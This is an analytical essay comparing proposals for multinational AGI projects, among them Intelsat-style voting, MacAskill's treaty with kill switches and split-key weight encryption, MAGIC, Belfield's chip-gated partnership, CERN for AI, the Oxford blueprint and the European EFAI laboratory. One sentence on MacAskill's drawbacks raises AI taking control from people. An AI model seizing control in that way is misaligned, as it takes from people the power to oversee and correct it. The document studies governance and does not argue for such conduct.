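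Most of Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards would work without a merger. The government could require several companies to report dangerous abilities, admit auditors and get an independent board's approval before large training runs. If all of them faced the same limits, they would also have less reason to race. Several companies would be harder to supervise than one project, but the government could still merge them later if inspection failed. Breaking up a single project that already controlled the most capable AI in the world would be much harder.

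## Proposals for joint development by several countries

A single American project would leave one government in charge of the most advanced AI, so some people want several countries to build it together, though their aims differ. Seven European governments agreed in December 2026 to set up a joint laboratory because they want to catch up with the United States and China. Others want a place where scientists from many countries can pool safety research. Still others want one international project to hold a monopoly, at least for a time, on developing the most advanced systems.

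These aims require different partners. Countries that want to catch up can leave out the leading countries. A monopoly is impossible without the United States, where most of the leading developers are. Safety research can include almost anyone and need not produce a frontier model. The aims can also conflict, since a country that catches up becomes another competitor in the race that supporters of a monopoly want to end.

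### Intelsat

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, models his proposal on Intelsat, the organisation of states that ran communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In 1961 President Kennedy wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in space, and American engineers were ahead in communications satellites. Without government intervention, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built a system that served mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, and told it to work with other nations on a worldwide system.

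The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement on communications satellites in 1964. Members invested and received votes in proportion to their expected use of the satellites, and negotiators estimated that use from international telephone traffic. In return for their investment, members got satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. The US had the most traffic, so it began with 60.1 percent of the votes. A limit on newcomers' votes guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent.

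For fourteen kinds of important decision, the US needed another 12.5 percent of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so the US had to win over at least some Europeans. On certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could therefore delay those decisions but not block them permanently. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

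The US got these terms by promising to renegotiate them later. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, the US could hold no more than 40 percent of the votes, and COMSAT no longer managed the system. Intelsat then faced competition from national and regional satellites, and finally from fibre-optic cables. It had to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination forced it to cut them in poor countries too. The end of the Cold War removed much of the original American motive, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

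Intelsat, whose satellites covered every continent by 1969, shows that countries can own and run a valuable technology together. It is weaker evidence that they can develop one together, because COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the partners signed, and companies competed for the contracts to build the equipment. The members shared a service and its costs more than they shared research. Free riding was also easy to control, because members paid for the service they used.

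MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that AI has more military value than communications satellites, and that governments have been much less involved in developing it. They note that the US depends more on its allies this time, particularly for chips and the machines that make them. But everyone at the 1964 talks expected America's lead to shrink, so the promise to renegotiate had value for the Europeans. If AI helps its leading developer pull further ahead, partners who wait for better terms may get worse ones.

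### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (MacAskill, Forethought, January 2026) proposes a design and includes a draft treaty. MacAskill called the design work in progress and expected many of the details to be wrong. His definition of AGI is stricter than the one in OpenAI's charter, as it requires AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

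Nine countries would found the project. Five of them, the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the chip supply. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build its models, and members would ban frontier training outside it. The project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt.

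The US would own 52 percent of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. MacAskill reserves 10 percent for countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, but only countries could vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, including what goals to give a model, whether to deploy it and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The founders' consent matters more than the vote count. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and those shares dropped out of the count, the US would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. That is enough for a two-thirds majority, but the US would still have to persuade five other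 founders.

MacAskill does not list starting a larger training run among the major decisions, so the US could presumably order one on its own. It could also vote down a pause that every other member wanted.

He worries that the US might seize the project once it succeeded, since half of the data centres would be on American soil. He therefore wants the leaders of every founding country to have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could read them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. This would protect stored weights better than weights in use, because chips need them in a usable form to run the model. A government that controlled the building might copy the weights while the model was running, or disconnect the kill switch before anyone used it.

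The monopoly also would not last if countries outside the project kept training. In MacAskill's proposal, countries that agreed to stop would receive cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and the 10 percent of shares. Half of those shares would be divided equally among the countries and half according to population. If the project were worth $10 trillion, the half divided equally would give each of 190 countries about $2.6 billion. Countries that kept training would get none of this, and members would cut off AI-related trade with them.

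Outsiders who received such benefits from a chip consortium would be free riding, but this project would provide them in exchange for not racing. The other economic problem is persuading the US to join, since it could try to build AGI alone. MacAskill suggests that joining would give the US shared costs, better access to foreign talent and the first claim on scarce chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chips or the machines needed to make them. He admits that such threats look unlikely now, but thinks governments might behave very differently if they believed AGI was close.

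The value of sharing costs depends on how expensive training runs become, which is very uncertain. MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a plan for middle-sized powers, projects a cost of $6.6 billion in 2028, growing by a factor of 2.4 each year, which implies about $38 billion in 2030. At $38 billion, the largest American companies could pay for the run themselves.

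MacAskill tentatively prefers his project to regulated private companies, an American government project or one led by the United Nations, but he concedes several drawbacks. More bureaucracy could let rivals overtake the project, or lead to mistakes that end with AI taking control from people. Secrets would be harder to keep with more partners. The project would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would, and might innovate less. He says limiting the founders to a small group is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to give more than one country a meaningful say.

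### MAGIC and the allied partnership

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter monopoly in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. It would focus on safety, work under tight security and share the benefits fairly among its members. Companies could still develop narrow AI, such as a program that reads X-rays.

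The three researchers did not try to show that a moratorium was politically feasible or work out the laws that would enforce it, which may be the hardest parts. MacAskill's project could start without China and hope to attract it later, but a worldwide ban has to cover every country that can train a frontier model. MAGIC also offers less to private developers, because it would end their most valuable line of research, whereas MacAskill's project would give some of them contracts and let them buy shares.

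In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency to monitor countries' AI rules, and a treaty under which only countries with approved rules could import advanced chips. Belfield suggests that governments could enforce limits on frontier training because a very large training run needs advanced chips and a huge data centre, which is hard to hide. Many of the steps in making the chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

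Under this system, the US, its allies and AI companies would form a public-private partnership to train frontier models at secure shared facilities. They would begin with a pilot project, invest more depending on its results, and then bring in the remaining frontier projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. A government would risk less by joining this partnership than by signing MacAskill's treaty, because it could leave after a disappointing pilot. However, the partnership would have to compete with the other frontier projects until it absorbed them.

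Belfield also hopes that joint facilities would be more secure. He cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no AI company had reached level three, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Keeping out a capable state would require level four or five. A few shared sites would be easier to guard than many private ones, but a successful thief would get more from each.

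Any ban needs a way to tell which training runs are too dangerous. Governments had begun to use the amount of computation as a measure, and Belfield gives 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the usual threshold for extra scrutiny. He expects it to rise so that it continues to cover only the largest models, but a ban on dangerous abilities would need a threshold that falls as developers learn to get the same results with less computation. Suppose, hypothetically, that the computation required halved every year. After three years, a run that once took 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take an eighth of that and escape the ban. Inspectors would have to lower the limit every year and watch more and more companies. Belfield acknowledges that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

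### "CERN for AI"

Several proposals for a more open kind of cooperation are modeled on CERN. In 2017 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a "CERN for AI", an international effort to teach machines to read. The next year CLAIRE, a network of European researchers, proposed a central laboratory along similar lines. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised to pool Europe's resources for AI research, as CERN does for physics.

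CERN's members pay roughly in line with their national income. Germany pays the most, about a fifth of the total, but every member has one vote in CERN's council. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public. Physicists from many countries design their own experiments and run them on the shared accelerators.

Anyone can read CERN's results without paying, but this does little harm because no member loses customers when another member's physicists learn something. Governments still pay because their physicists want to build and run the experiments and because local companies can win contracts.

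AI researchers also need equipment that few of them can afford alone, and they share many basic questions. But a better training method could be worth billions of dollars to a rival. If a CERN for AI published such methods, it would help the companies its members were trying to catch up with. If it kept them secret, its members would have to agree on who could use them. CERN largely avoids this problem by publishing openly. CERN has used its main accelerator since 2008, whereas AI chips fall behind within a few years, so governments would have to keep agreeing to buy new ones.

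CERN is a better model for safety research, since members gain when outsiders use the results. China could take part for the same reason. A joint laboratory would have difficulty getting access to the best AI models, which belong to private companies. Without that access, its scientists might spend their time on dangers that the leading developers had already dealt with.

Europe has so far taken only a small step in this direction. RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is a "virtual institute" that brings together researchers and resources without a central site like CERN's. It began in November 2025 and was still in its pilot phase in June 2026, when the Commission was looking for scientists to advise it, according to era.gv.at's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026).

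### The Oxford blueprint and Airbus

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle-sized powers build frontier models without the US or China. The paper, co-written by AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that the US controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. Countries that use American or Chinese models risk losing access or having their data copied, but those that avoid them risk falling behind economically and militarily.

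Pooling would save these countries money mainly on training. Ten countries that shared a $6.6 billion training run would pay $660 million each, and all ten could use the result.

Abecassis and colleagues are optimistic about what these countries could contribute. They cite Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips, and expected the EU to have five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000. The EU has since raised its plan to seven, but companies were only beginning to bid for them in July 2026, according to McNeil's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). A joint project also wouldn't get all those chips, because paying customers will want much of the capacity. The tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026).

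According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China. That number includes people who left for American companies years ago and would need a reason to return, so it overstates how much talent is readily available.

The blueprint recommends a few core facilities, so that enough good researchers work in the same place. Members would contribute money, computers, data or people, and their rights to use the models could depend on how much they gave. This would limit free riding much as MCC's fees did, if the partners kept the weights closed. It would not work with a freely available model, such as the one Project Tapestry plans. Appointed leaders would make quick decisions under the supervision of member states. The blueprint sets no voting shares, so it leaves open how much power the largest contributor would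 have.

Private companies in the member countries would get cheap access to the joint model and build products on it. This would appeal to a medical software firm, but less to Mistral, the French developer, which would face a subsidised competitor. China and the US would stay outside the project. The partners would still need American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues admit, so Washington could slow the project by restricting sales.

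Airbus is the more encouraging precedent for countries that want to catch up. French and German aircraft makers founded it in 1970 to compete with American companies, and Spanish and British firms joined over the next decade. The partners each made parts of the aircraft, and their governments lent money for new models. In 2003 Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time.

That took more than thirty years. Airlines keep an aircraft for decades, so a latecomer with a good design can still find buyers, whereas AI developers often replace a model within a year. Dividing work among countries can also cause delays. The Airbus A380 fell about two years behind schedule, partly because German and French engineers used different versions of the same design software and the wiring did not fit.

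The joint project also has to be better than using open models. Abecassis and colleagues argue that governments will probably restrict the release of open models once they become too dangerous. A year later, open models were still available as the cheaper option. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best one, from China, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale.

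### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. They plan a non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for investors and needs too much computing power for universities, according to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026).

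Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the laboratory's expected start as the second quarter of 2027 and its subject as frontier AI models. The official announcement mentions open science and going "beyond large language models". On that description, EFAI is closer to precompetitive research than to joint frontier development. It could become the latter if its researchers find a new approach and the partners pay to build a leading model with it.

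The laboratory will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chip maker AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits, have promised €800 million over five years. The governments also plan to provide 100 million hours of computing on AI chips each year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. At an illustrative price of €2 an hour, this would be worth another €1 billion over five years.

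These sums are large for a research laboratory but small for a frontier developer. Google's parent, Alphabet, plans to spend so much on capital in 2026 that it would match EFAI's starting budget about every two days. A single training run is a fairer comparison, and the blueprint projected that the most expensive run of 2026 would cost $1.1 billion, almost all of EFAI's starting budget. The Commission estimates that building one gigafactory would cost four or five times as much.

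The founders intend to set EFAI up as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form for joint projects by at least three EU states. The Commission has promised to speed up approval. EU law gives the states most of the votes in such a consortium, however much the companies contribute. But companies that provide most of the cash can influence the work without a majority of votes, because the laboratory needs them to keep paying. AMD also has an interest in research that runs well on its chips. Independent scientists will have some influence through an advisory committee, whose members include Piotr Sankowski, the head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

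Open science will let countries that paid nothing use the results. It will also let American and Chinese developers use them, and they could apply a new method with far more chips than EFAI has. The founders would keep more of the benefit from the researchers themselves, who would live in Europe and might start companies there. SEMATECH had to worry about foreigners using research that American taxpayers had funded, but EFAI has chosen openness from the start. Openness also leaves little to steal, unless the laboratory produces a model too dangerous to release.

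### How the designs compare

| Design | Limit on free riding | Security of weights | Power of the largest member | Private developers | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's project | Rewards for outsiders who stop training | Encrypted parts held by the founders | US controls ordinary decisions | Work under contract and may buy shares | May join, but not as a founder |
| MAGIC | Ban on outside development | One highly secure institution | Depends on how members divide the votes | Restricted to narrow AI | Must accept the ban for it to work |
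| Allied partnership | Chips only for countries with approved rules | A few guarded sites | US leads | Join as partners | Agreement at the last stage |
| "CERN for AI" | Little need if the work is basic or about safety | Few secrets if members publish | One vote per country at CERN | Outside, though scientists need their models | Could join safety research |
| Oxford blueprint | Rights that match contributions | Members' own computers where possible | No voting shares proposed | Build products on the joint model | Outside |
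| EFAI | Little, because the science is open | Few secrets unless it builds a dangerous model | States hold most votes | Companies provide money and chips | Outside, but can use published results |

The US is unlikely to give up control of frontier development in return for one vote among many, so a joint monopoly will probably have to resemble early Intelsat more than CERN. Smaller countries would then accept American control of most decisions in exchange for a veto over a few. They would have more power in a project without the US, but the programme would be weaker.

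Sharing control also makes the project harder to secure. Each country that can inspect the weights or hold a copy makes it harder for the US to seize the project but gives spies another target. MacAskill's split encryption is meant to provide both security and shared control, but it depends on technology that may not work well enough.

### Speeding the race and concentrating power

A joint project could make dangerous AI arrive sooner. The training runs MacAskill proposes would be several times larger than those companies would pay for, and he accepts that this would speed up development. China might respond to an allied monopoly by spending more on AI, particularly if members also stopped trading with it. Catch-up projects pose a smaller version of this risk because they add another developer and another group of governments that dislike falling behind.

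MacAskill replies that control is worth more than delay. Suppose, with invented dates, that separate companies would reach AGI in 2032 with a six-month lead over the nearest rival, and a joint project would reach it in 2030 with a two-year lead. The world would have two fewer years to prepare, but once the dangerous system existed, the project could pause for eighteen months longer than the companies could and still be ahead. This is a good trade if safety work is much more productive at that stage and the members would actually pause, but not if most of the necessary work takes years of basic research or the project uses its lead to keep advancing.

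The partners' record of restraint would matter more than their technical lead, but no earlier project offers much evidence of how partners show restraint. Intelsat's members wanted satellites as soon as possible, and the aircraft makers that founded Airbus wanted to sell aircraft. A government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars would also find it hard to tell voters that the machines were idle.

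The other danger is concentrated power, as with a single national project. The members could use a decisive lead to entrench themselves even if they began as democracies, and people in non-member countries would have no vote on the project.

MacAskill thinks a coalition is safer than the likely alternative of one government controlling AGI alone. He argues that each member would fear domination by the others and insist on checks, and that the leaders of several democracies are unlikely to all want a dictatorship. This is a fair argument against a purely American project. It is less convincing against having several regulated companies develop AGI, which would spread power more widely, as MacAskill acknowledges in one of his main hesitations. The blueprint would also spread power by giving other countries their own frontier model, but it would do this by adding a competitor.

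A coalition's checks also have to work after the project succeeds, when the largest member has the most to gain by ignoring them. Intelsat's voting rules were never tested in a comparable way. Its members usually agreed, and a European country that lost a vote could still use its telephone cables.
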